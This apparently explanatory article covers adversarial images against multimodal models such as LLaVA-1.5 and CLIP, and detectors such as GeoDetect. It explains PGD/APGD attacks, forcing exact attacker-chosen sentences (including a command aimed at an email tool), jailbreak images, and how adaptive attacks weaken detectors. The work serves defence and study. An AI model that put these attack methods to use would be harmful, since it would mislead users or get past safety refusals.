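# Detecting adversarial images and hardening vision encoders in multimodal language models

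## How does a multimodal model read an image, and how can a small change mislead it?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input, so a user can upload a photograph and ask a question about it. A separate network, the vision encoder, first turns the image into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what the image shows), and the language model works from those instead of the pixels. An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong answer, or an answer the attacker chose. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice, because it only has to change the embeddings.

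Researchers have worked on two broad defences. Detectors flag an image if its embeddings, or other traces of its processing, look abnormal. Robust encoders are vision encoders trained so that small pixel changes barely affect the embeddings. Most of the evidence on both comes from open models such as CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which anyone can download and inspect. It is much less clear how well this evidence applies to current commercial systems.

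### One image through LLaVA-1.5

Many of these experiments target LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from CLIP's vision encoder, a small projection network and the language model Vicuna.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a train. Software pads it to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the encoder receives 338,688 numbers. The encoder, a Vision Transformer, divides the image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each one using information from the others. A change in one corner can therefore alter the vectors for the rest of the image. The output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, according to a recap of the design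 in *X-LLaVA* (2024).

These vectors have the wrong length for the language model, which wasn't built to process them, so the projection network translates them. The original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, used a single matrix $W$ to compute $H = W \cdot Z$, where $Z$ holds the encoder's output and $H$ the translated vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) notes that in the version with 7 billion parameters, each translated vector has 4,096 numbers, the same length as the word embeddings of Vicuna, its language model.

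The language model then processes the 576 vectors as if they were words. They come after the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and before the user's question, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) states. Vicuna then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

LLaVA-1.5's developers trained the projection network alone on 558,000 image-caption pairs, then trained it together with the language model on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. They kept the encoder frozen throughout, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes for the LLaVA design. The encoder therefore still has the weights OpenAI published, and an attacker can study it without using LLaVA.

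Newer open models use variations of the same design. InternVL3.5-14B takes 448 × 448 pixels and merges each 2 × 2 block of visual tokens into one, which leaves 256 tokens per view of the image, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

### What CLIP learned

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs into a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each training step embedded a batch of 32,768 pairs and moved each image's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of the 32,767 other texts.

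The yardstick for "towards" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, and it ignores their lengths. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

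where $\tau$ is a scaling factor that the model learns along the way. The loss is small when the true text scores well above the rest. CLIP's training averages this with the mirror-image loss, which starts from each text and looks for its image.

A model with this training can classify pictures into categories nobody trained it to sort ("zero-shot" classification). The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence lies closest in angle to the image:

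$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $t_k$ is the sentence for class $k$, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the image and text encoders. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "cat" at (0, 1) and "dog" at (1, 0), and the encoder placed a cat photograph at (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.8 for cat and 0.6 for dog, so the model correctly answers "cat". If an attacker can turn the image embedding by about 16 degrees, to (0.8, 0.6), the scores swap and the model answers "dog", without any change to the text or its embeddings.

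(Zero-shot classification uses one vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA takes the grid of patch vectors. An attack on one is not automatically an attack on the other, but the same layers produce both.)

### What 4/255 means

Experiments usually set a perturbation budget, ε, to limit how much an attacker may alter an image. It caps the change to any single pixel value, expressed as a fraction of the 255 brightness steps between darkest and brightest. For an original image $x$ and an altered image $z$, the condition is $\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. With ε = 4/255, a pixel's red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The same limit applies to its green and blue values and to every other pixel.

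Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) judge in *Robust CLIP* that the changes are completely imperceptible at 2/255, but that a user who pays close attention could notice something at 4/255. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists some budgets that limit the number of altered values instead of the size of each change. A defence that works under one kind of budget may not work under another.

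Changes far too small for the eye to see can make CLIP misclassify most images. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports tests of a smaller CLIP encoder in which each pixel value changed by at most 1/255 of its range. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 1.0% on a set of pet breeds and from 83.9% to 0.7% on a set of food photographs. Of the nine datasets tested, accuracy held up best on a collection of general objects, where it fell from 85.7% to 14.7%.

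A small change can mislead a model partly because its effects add up across many input values. Suppose a network's output responds equally strongly to each of the 338,688 input values, rising with some and falling with others. The effects of random noise of size ε mostly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of the number of values, about 582. An attacker who knows the direction of each response can choose every change to push the output the same way, so the total grows with the full 338,688. This makes the attacker's pattern nearly six hundred times as effective as random noise of the same size. Real networks respond unevenly and nonlinearly, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it explains why a model can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on a deliberate pattern of the same strength.

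### Finding the pattern: PGD and APGD

An attacker works out which way to change each pixel by adapting the method used to train neural networks. Training computes a loss (a number for how wrong the output is) and its gradient with respect to the model's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

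The crudest method takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. It is cheap, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that it turned out to understate how vulnerable models are. A gradient describes the network's response only close to the current image, and after a long step the description is out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

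$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}))\right)$$

$L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection that gives the method its name. The projection moves any value outside the budget back to the edge. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, the red value of 120 can rise to 124 in four steps, and a fifth upward step leaves it at 124. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from several such points.

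Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments used small images of handwritten digits and simple objects, and the conjecture assumed that PGD was run well, which in practice it often wasn't. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that the result depends heavily on the step size, and that a poor choice makes a weak model look robust.

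Their remedy, APGD (the A is for "auto"), sets its own step size. It starts with a step of twice the budget and reviews its progress at checkpoints, the first two of which fall at steps 22 and 41 in a run of 100. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. Each step also carries over some of the previous one's direction. The attacker chooses only the number of steps and doesn't have to search for a good step size on every new model. APGD was also modestly stronger than PGD. Averaged over the models that Croce and Hein compared, accuracy under APGD was between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points lower than under the best fixed setting of PGD, depending on the loss. Croce and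 Hein then combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks and tried the set on more than 50 defended image classifiers from published papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had claimed, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten points.

One of Croce and Hein's examples shows how a classifier can look more robust than it is. The classifier was so confident in its answers that computer arithmetic rounded nearly all of its gradients to zero, so PGD had no direction to follow and failed. When Croce and Hein divided the classifier's output scores by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, the attack worked.

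### Spoiling the answer, forcing a sentence, jailbreaking

Against a multimodal model the loss comes from the text it generates. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it as

$$L(x, p, y) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

which is small when the model, given image $x$ and prompt $p$, finds the sentence $y$ likely token by token. What the attacker does with this loss depends on the goal.

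An attacker who only wants the answer to be wrong sets $y$ to a correct caption and raises the loss. This makes the correct caption unlikely but doesn't determine what the model produces instead. Schlarmann and colleagues used APGD to run this attack on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with its original encoder. The table gives the model's scores on two captioning tasks (in CIDEr, explained below) and two question-answering tasks (in percentage accuracy).

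| Task | Clean images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| VQAv2 questions | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TextVQA questions | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

To force a chosen sentence, the attacker instead puts that sentence in place of $y$ and lowers the loss until the model produces it. This takes more computation. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000 steps per image and found the attack much less successful with 500. With 10,000 steps at 2/255, they tried six target texts on 25 images each and got the exact text every time. The targets included advice to sell one's stocks, a web link, and a line formatted as a command to an email tool. The victim is an honest user who asks a model about a doctored picture they found somewhere.

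The attacker behind a jailbreak image is usually the user, who wants the model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Jain and colleagues express the aim as maximising the probability that the output contains forbidden content. Experiments often allow much larger perturbation budgets for these attacks (Schlarmann and colleagues went up to 64/255), which is reasonable because a user attacking the model doesn't need to hide the noise from anyone.

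### What the attacker has and what the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, as in all the attacks above. For open models, this could be anyone with a suitable computer. If the target is a commercial model whose weights are secret, the attacker may instead try a transfer attack, crafting the image on an open model and hoping it also works on the target. Schlarmann and colleagues tested images crafted on OpenFlamingo against LLaVA-1.5, whose captioning score fell to 25.5. Images crafted on LLaVA-1.5 lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 on clean images to 8.3. The two models have different language models and connecting parts, but both build on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. This is close to the easiest case for transfer, so it is weak evidence about targets with unrelated encoders. There is also some evidence from a commercial system. Jain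 and colleagues recount a 2023 attack in which images crafted on open encoders made Google's Bard chatbot describe pictures wrongly, but Bard was an early product and, according to Schlarmann and colleagues, the perturbations were large.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Against a detector, the attacker looks for an image that misleads the model while keeping the detector's score in the normal range, typically by adding that score to the loss. Knowing the defence is separate from having the model's weights. Malik and colleagues, for instance, test one group of defences against an attacker who has the model's architecture, weights and gradients but does not know that the operator randomly transforms each image before the model receives it. They call this setting "black-box", a term that elsewhere means having no access to the model's internals.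 A good result against such an attacker shows that the defence works while it stays secret. Croce and Hein observe that stronger or adapted attacks had broken most of the defences published before 2020.

### Why the image, and why the encoder

Text can also be attacked, but gradients help the attacker less. A pixel value can go up by one step without visibly changing the picture. With text, the gradient may indicate that the embedding of "train" should shift slightly in some direction, but there is generally no token at that spot, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and search by trial and error. Malik and colleagues accordingly call continuous image inputs far more susceptible to manipulation than discrete text. The difference persists inside the language model, where vectors for text tokens come from a fixed table, while the 576 vectors from the projection network can take values that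 match no word. Of the 65 attacks and vulnerability analyses that Jain and colleagues catalogue, 58 involve images or video, though that count also reflects where researchers chose to look.

The attacker's changes to the pixels can affect the rest of the model only through the vision encoder. If the embeddings hardly moved, the projection network and the language model would receive nearly the same input as for the clean image, and the answer would be nearly the same. An attacker can leave the language model out of the calculation and search for the image, within the perturbation budget, whose embeddings are furthest from the original's.

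Malik and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the vulnerability comes mainly through the encoder. Their evidence is that strong random transformations of the image restore much of an undefended model's performance. This shows that the adversarial pattern is easily disrupted, but it does not by itself show that the encoder is the weak point. The transfer of attacks between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 is better evidence, because the encoder is the main thing the two models share. The transfer is also a practical danger, because many open models use CLIP or one of its variants off the shelf, and a flaw in a popular encoder becomes a flaw in every model built on it. Repairing the encoder could help all of those models at once.

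### Two defences and three measures

A detector screens images without changing the model. It computes a score for each image, such as the distance between its embedding and those of ordinary pictures, and the operator refuses or sets aside images that score above a threshold. A robust encoder instead processes every image and is meant to produce embeddings that change little under attack. Developers obtain one mainly through adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images newly generated during training. This can lower clean performance, the model's score on unaltered images.

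Studies of detectors mostly report AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random clean one. A detector with an AUC of 90% ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly, while guessing gives 50%. A second measure, FPR95, is the false alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of adversarial images. An FPR95 of 20% means that the detector flags one clean image in five at that threshold.

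A detector can have a high AUC and still be impractical, because adversarial images are presumably rare. If 100 of 100,000 uploads are adversarial, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% catches 95 of them but also flags 19,980 innocent images. Even an FPR95 of 1% would mean 999 false alarms, more than ten for each attack caught. Both measures also depend on which adversarial images the testers used, so a near-perfect score on plain PGD images is weak evidence that the detector will catch images an adaptive attacker has designed to evade it.

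Researchers usually test a robust encoder by attacking the whole multimodal model and measuring how well it still performs. They score captioning tasks with CIDEr, which compares a generated caption with several that people wrote for the same image and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Higher scores are better and can exceed 100. LLaVA-1.5 scores 115.5 on clean COCO images, where its captions are close to the human ones, and 3.1 under attack, where they have almost nothing in common with them. CIDEr does not distinguish a harmless mistake from a planted message, so when an attack tries to force a specific sentence, researchers count how often that exact text appears in the output.

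## How can distance from ordinary images expose an adversarial one?

A vision encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ordinary photographs produce only a small share of the possible embeddings, which vary widely in a few directions and very little in the rest. An attacker who changes pixels to make the model answer wrongly has no reason to preserve this pattern, and the altered image's embedding often lands where those of clean images rarely do. A detector can therefore compare a new image's embedding with stored clean ones and flag the image if it is unusually far from them.

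Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In 2018 Ma and colleagues detected adversarial images using local intrinsic dimensionality, and Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial and out-of-distribution images (both formulas are below). In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such measures also work on models that learn from image-text pairs. They might not, because CLIP learns to place images near their captions rather than to output labels. Some models then blend the image and text embeddings, which could change which images are neighbours.

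The same five researchers presented an earlier detector, GAD-VLP, in 2025. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) describe it as applying four geometric measures to the embeddings of image-text models. GeoDetect uses the same four measures and adds a theory of why they should work.

### The shape of the clean cloud

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues began by checking how unevenly clean embeddings spread. One of their measures is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of embeddings really uses. Write the embeddings as the rows of a matrix and take its singular values (roughly, how far the cloud of embeddings extends along each of its axes). Dividing each one by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

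$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

If a cloud of points in a plane extends equally far in both directions, the shares are ½ and ½ and the effective rank is 2. If it extends twenty times as far in one direction as in the other, the shares are about 0.95 and 0.05 and the effective rank is 1.2. On a set of ImageNet-style photographs, the image-text models had a lower effective rank (adjusted for the number of dimensions) than ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, so their embeddings are concentrated in fewer directions.

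Hasanebrahimi and colleagues next examined where attacks move embeddings in a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They found the ten directions in which clean embeddings vary most and rebuilt every embedding from those ten alone. The reconstruction error was larger for attacked embeddings than for clean ones. Attacked embeddings also had more of their length in the directions in which clean embeddings vary least.

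This supports the basic idea, but it doesn't show that detection depends on the extra unevenness of image-text models' embeddings. The 2018 detectors had already shown promise on classifiers, whose embeddings are more evenly spread by the same measure.

### Four scores

In a simplified example, embeddings have only two numbers, and the clean ones centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first number and 0.01 in the second. Most clean points therefore form a long, thin streak, within 4 units of the centre in the first number and 0.2 in the second. An attack moves a clean image's embedding about 0.5 units, from (2, 0.05) to (1.8, 0.5), which is slightly nearer the centre (1.87 units away instead of 2.00). A detector that used straight-line distance from the centre would rate the attacked image as more normal than the original.

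The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the shape of the cloud:

$$\mathrm{Mahal}(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the new embedding, $\mu$ is the average clean embedding, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Because the numbers vary independently in this example, the formula divides each squared deviation by its variance. The clean embedding scores $\sqrt{2^2/4 + 0.05^2/0.01} = \sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.1. The attacked one scores $\sqrt{1.8^2/4 + 0.5^2/0.01} = \sqrt{25.81}$, or about 5.1. Nearly all of the second score comes from the direction in which clean images hardly vary. The detector needs plenty of clean images because the formula gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest variances, which are hard to estimate well.

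The k-nearest-neighbour score requires no estimate of the cloud's overall shape. It is the average distance from the new embedding to the $k$ closest clean ones:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th closest. In the example, a clean embedding in the middle of the streak has neighbours close by, while the attacked one, at a height of 0.5, is at least 0.3 from nearly every clean embedding. This score also suits clouds that bend or fall into separate clumps, which a single average and covariance matrix describe badly.

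Kernel density estimation measures how crowded the clean embeddings are around the new one:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K_H(z - z_j)$$

The kernel $K_H$ is largest at distance zero and decreases with distance, at a rate set by $H$. GeoDetect uses a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel with a width of 0.1. Ignoring a constant factor, a clean embedding at distance 0.1 adds 0.61 to the sum, and one at distance 0.5 adds about 0.000004. A low density suggests an adversarial image, so the detector flags images that score below the threshold.

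Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the least intuitive of the four. It estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance:

$$\frac{k}{\log(r_{\max}/r_1) + \log(r_{\max}/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_{\max}/r_k)}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the distance to the furthest of the $k$ neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number found. If they lie on a flat sheet, it quadruples the number, and in more dimensions the growth is faster still. Suppose a clean embedding has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its LID score is 1.7. An embedding well outside the cloud might have its four nearest neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, which gives a score of 12.5. From out there, hardly any neighbours are close and then many appear at once, just as they would in a space of many dimensions. Only the ratios of distances matter, so the score can be high even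 if the distances themselves are ordinary.

The same formulas work on any set of vectors, and researchers have also applied the Mahalanobis distance to the internal states of language models.

### How GeoDetect uses them

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested four image-text models. Two are versions of CLIP with different image encoders, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, also have a network that combines the image and text embeddings into one. Unlike multimodal language models such as LLaVA, none of the four generates free text.

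To score an image, GeoDetect computes its embedding and compares it with those of a random batch of clean images, 128 for CLIP and 64 for ALBEF and TCL. The Mahalanobis distance instead uses the average and covariance of the whole clean dataset. The nearest-neighbour score uses the ten closest images in the batch. LID uses 100 of the 128 on CLIP, so it covers most of the batch rather than a small neighbourhood. Three of the scores use only the final output of the image encoder, and the detector compares each with a threshold. LID gives one score for each of several layers, including the fused network if the model has one, and a logistic regression (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum) combines them to classify the image.

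Measuring these distances takes little computing time once the encoder has run. Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed GeoDetect's nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis versions at 6.0 to 6.2 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100 processor, including the encoder run. A simple confidence score that needs the same encoder run took 5.8 to 5.9 milliseconds.

The attacks changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 over ten steps. An image-only attack pushed the image embedding away from its original position. A joint attack did the same and changed one token of the text. A third attack, on ALBEF and TCL, changed the image to move the fused embedding. The 8/255 limit is rather large, since LLaVA-1.5's scores collapse at 2/255. Larger pixel changes usually move the embedding further, so these tests probably make detection look easier than it would be against fainter attacks.

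Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, used a random 80% to set the thresholds and train the logistic regression, and tested on the remaining 20%. The test images therefore came from the same attack as the images used for fitting. This matters less for the three single scores, because AUC depends only on how a score ranks the images, not on a threshold. It matters more for LID, because its logistic regression learns how to weight the layers from examples of that attack. In practice, all four methods need a threshold. FPR95 assumes a threshold that catches 95% of adversarial images, which an operator can't set without examples of the attack. The operator could choose a threshold from clean images alone, say one that flags 1% of them, but then wouldn't know what share of attacks it catches.

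### Results against the image-only attack

The baseline for comparison was MCM (maximum concept matching), a method from 2022 for spotting out-of-distribution images with CLIP. MCM takes the similarities $s_k$ from zero-shot classification, turns them into shares that add up to 1, and uses the largest share as its score:

$$\max_k \frac{\exp(s_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

$T$ is a constant that controls how much the shares differ. A low score means no class fits much better than the others, which is a reason to suspect the image.

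The table shows results for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP under the image-only attack. Each cell lists AUC, then FPR95, both in percent. The datasets are standard collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have ten classes, CIFAR-100 and Food-101 have about a hundred, and ImageNet has a thousand.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | STL-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
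| MCM | 65.47 / 82.88 | 41.13 / 94.15 | 86.10 / 60.35 | 95.82 / 17.92 | 91.70 / 40.18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.00 | 99.65 / 1.62 | 100 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.00 |
| LID | 100 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.00 | 99.31 / 1.87 | 100 / 0.00 | 99.98 / 0.06 |
| Mahalanobis | 100 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.00 | 96.62 / 9.32 | 99.88 / 0.33 | 99.79 / 1.16 |
| Kernel density | 100 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.00 | 98.72 / 7.24 | 99.87 / 0.26 | 100 / 0.00 |

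All four distance scores beat MCM on every dataset, mostly by a wide margin. But MCM is a weak baseline, because it measures the model's confidence, which a successful attack need not reduce. In the earlier cat and dog example, the attack swapped similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, which changed the answer but not the MCM score. On CIFAR-100, MCM's AUC of 41.13 means that the model tended to be more confident on attacked images than on clean ones.

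Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a similar confidence score on three encoders, three datasets and five attacks, and its AUC ranged from 58.27 to 99.98. It usually did better on CIFAR-10 than on STL-10, the reverse of the order in the table. The score's performance evidently depends on the details of the model and the attack, so a detector can look very good or very bad compared with it, depending on which models and attacks the testers chose.

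ImageNet is the hardest case for every distance score in the table. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were adversarial, the nearest-neighbour detector, with an FPR95 of 1.62%, would raise about 1,600 false alarms, and the Mahalanobis detector about 9,300.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested image-text retrieval, in which a model matches photographs with captions, on the Flickr30k and COCO datasets. They used only LID and nearest neighbours there because, they say, the other two scores need class labels, though the formulas as printed contain none. If those scores do need labels, that limits where an operator could use them, since chatbot users upload all sorts of pictures and nobody labels them by class.

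For CLIP, the nearest-neighbour detector was again nearly perfect, with an AUC of at least 99.5 on both collections. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, it raised no false alarms on Flickr30k under the image-only attack. This is limited reassurance because the usual Flickr30k test set has 1,000 photographs, so a fifth of it is only about 200 clean images. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of clean images on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 200.

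Attacks on TCL were harder to detect. Under the image-only attack on Flickr30k, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 96.10 but an FPR95 of 19.60%. LID had an FPR95 of 40.93%.

### When the attack aims at the fused embedding

The distance scores did much worse when the attack aimed at the fused embedding instead of the image embedding. These are the results for ALBEF on ImageNet, again with AUC first and FPR95 second.

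| Score | Image-only attack | Fused-embedding attack | Joint image and text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 92.15 / 25.38 | 63.03 / 97.59 | 92.14 / 24.94 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.60 / 7.23 | 51.92 / 93.61 | 98.64 / 7.33 |
| LID | 91.85 / 29.41 | 78.77 / 67.68 | 93.85 / 20.07 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.94 / 0.20 | 81.41 / 64.82 | 99.93 / 0.25 |
| Kernel density | 96.78 / 16.93 | 66.83 / 81.75 | 96.67 / 18.09 |

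The nearest-neighbour score has an AUC of 51.92, which is barely better than chance and worse than MCM. Mahalanobis does best of the five, but it would flag nearly two thirds of clean images to catch 95% of the attacks.

The likely reason is that the nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and density scores all use the image encoder's output, while this attack optimises the output of the fused network further on. The attack may need only a small shift in the encoder's output, which barely changes the distance to the nearest clean images. Mahalanobis distance can still detect a small shift in a direction where clean embeddings vary very little. LID includes measurements from the fused network, which may be why its performance dropped less than that of the nearest-neighbour score.

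The number of classes probably affects detection too. Against the same attack on ALBEF, the nearest-neighbour AUC was 99.27 on CIFAR-10. A random batch of 64 clean CIFAR-10 images contains about six from the same class as the image under test. With ImageNet's thousand classes, about 94% of such batches contain none, if the classes are equally common. Even a clean image then has no close neighbours in the batch, so distance is unlikely to distinguish it from an attacked one.

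The most awkward retrieval results are for TCL, where the nearest-neighbour AUC under the fused-embedding attack was 32.89 on Flickr30k and 33.89 on COCO. In about two out of three pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the attacked image was closer to its clean neighbours than the clean one was. The AUC for LID stayed well above chance, at 84.72 and 83.95.

The attacks in GeoDetect targeted the single vector that summarises the whole image, and three of its four scores use a single output of the image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 instead reads the 576 patch vectors. An attack on its answers only has to disturb those, and may leave the summary vector fairly normal. A distance-based detector for such a model should presumably use the vectors that the language model receives, but it would need new tests to establish how well that works.

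### Does the theory explain the results?

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that attacked embeddings should lie further from clean ones. It starts from the assumption that the attacker wants the attacked embeddings to follow as different a distribution as possible from the clean ones. From this they derive an optimal attacked embedding:

$$z' = \lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z$$

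where $z$ is the clean embedding, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. They interpret the formula as suppressing the directions that clean images use and amplifying the ones they don't.

But the formula multiplies the embedding's component in a direction with variance $v$ by $\lambda/(v+\lambda)$, which is always less than 1, so it doesn't amplify any direction. It shrinks widely used directions more than rarely used ones. In the two-number example with $\lambda = 1$, the clean embedding (2, 0.05) becomes about (0.40, 0.0495), and its Mahalanobis distance falls from 1.1 to 0.5, so the supposedly optimal attack would make the image look more ordinary.

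The argument is stronger if the embedding is then rescaled to its original length, which is reasonable for CLIP because cosine similarity ignores length. The rescaled embedding is about (1.99, 0.25), with a Mahalanobis distance of 2.65, and its component in the rarely used direction does grow in absolute terms.

In the main theorem, clean embeddings lie near a manifold, here meaning a line, sheet or higher-dimensional surface. Suppose a clean embedding is at most $\alpha$ from the manifold and its attacked version is at least $\gamma$ from it, with $\gamma > 3\alpha$. By the theorem, the attacked embedding is then farther on average from a randomly chosen clean embedding than the original was.

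This is false as stated. Suppose the clean embeddings lie evenly along a straight line from −10 to 10, so that $\alpha$ is 0. A clean embedding at 10 is on average 10 away from the others. If an attack moves it to (0, 1), one unit above the middle of the line, the conditions of the theorem are met, but its average distance to the clean embeddings drops to about 5.2. Moving towards the middle reduced the average distance far more than moving off the line increased it. The condition $\gamma > 3\alpha$ limits only how far embeddings are from the manifold, not how far they move along it.

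The theorem would be true if the manifold were also flat and the attack did not change the embedding's position along it. Perpendicular to the manifold, two clean embeddings would then be at most $2\alpha$ apart, while the attacked embedding would be more than $2\alpha$ from any clean one. Distances along the manifold would stay the same, so by Pythagoras the attacked embedding would be further than the original from every clean embedding, and therefore also further on average.

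Neither condition is safe to assume. The flatness condition fails, for example, if clean embeddings lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Two of them are then about 1.27 apart on average, but the centre is exactly 1 from all of them, so an attack that moved an embedding inwards would bring it closer to the rest on average. The same could happen in CLIP, because earlier work cited by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that its image and text embeddings lie on ellipsoidal shells. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also compared the clean and attacked distributions along each of the main directions of the embedding cloud and found the largest differences in the first twenty. The attacks therefore also shifted embeddings in the directions that clean images use most, and the theorem does not hold for that kind of movement.

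Even if both conditions held, the theorem would be of little use to a detector. Lifting the embedding at the end of the line straight up by 1 unit raises its average distance from 10 to about 10.1. That average already ranges from 5 in the middle to 10 at the ends among clean embeddings, so a rise of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The nearest-neighbour score works much better because it ignores distant points. With 128 reference embeddings spaced evenly along the line and $k = 10$, a clean embedding scores about 0.4 in the middle and 0.8 at the ends. The attacked one at (0, 1) scores about 1.1, so a threshold of 1 separates them, even though its average distance to the clean embeddings is about as low as that of any clean point. This detector needs a gap between the attacked embedding and its closest clean neighbours, and enough reference images to reveal it. The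 best evidence that such gaps exist in practice comes from measured results, which are strong for CLIP and poor for attacks on a fused embedding.

An attack can also succeed while keeping the image's embedding within the region of clean embeddings. An attacker could make a model mistake a cat for a dog by giving the cat photograph an embedding that ordinary dog photographs have. The attacks in these experiments mostly ended up outside that region because their loss did not penalize leaving it. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues added the detector's score to that loss, detection got worse in most cases.

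## What other signs of tampering can a detector measure?

An attack on a multimodal language model changes an image's pixels, which shifts its embeddings, alters how the language model processes them, and leads to a wrong or attacker-chosen answer. Distance from clean embeddings is a sign of tampering at only one of these stages, and in GeoDetect's tests it nearly disappeared when the attack targeted a later part of the network. Other detectors examine pixel statistics, how the embedding responds to text prompts or small edits, the language model's attention, or the answer itself. Except where noted, the attackers in the tests below did not know about the detector.

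### Statistics of the pixels

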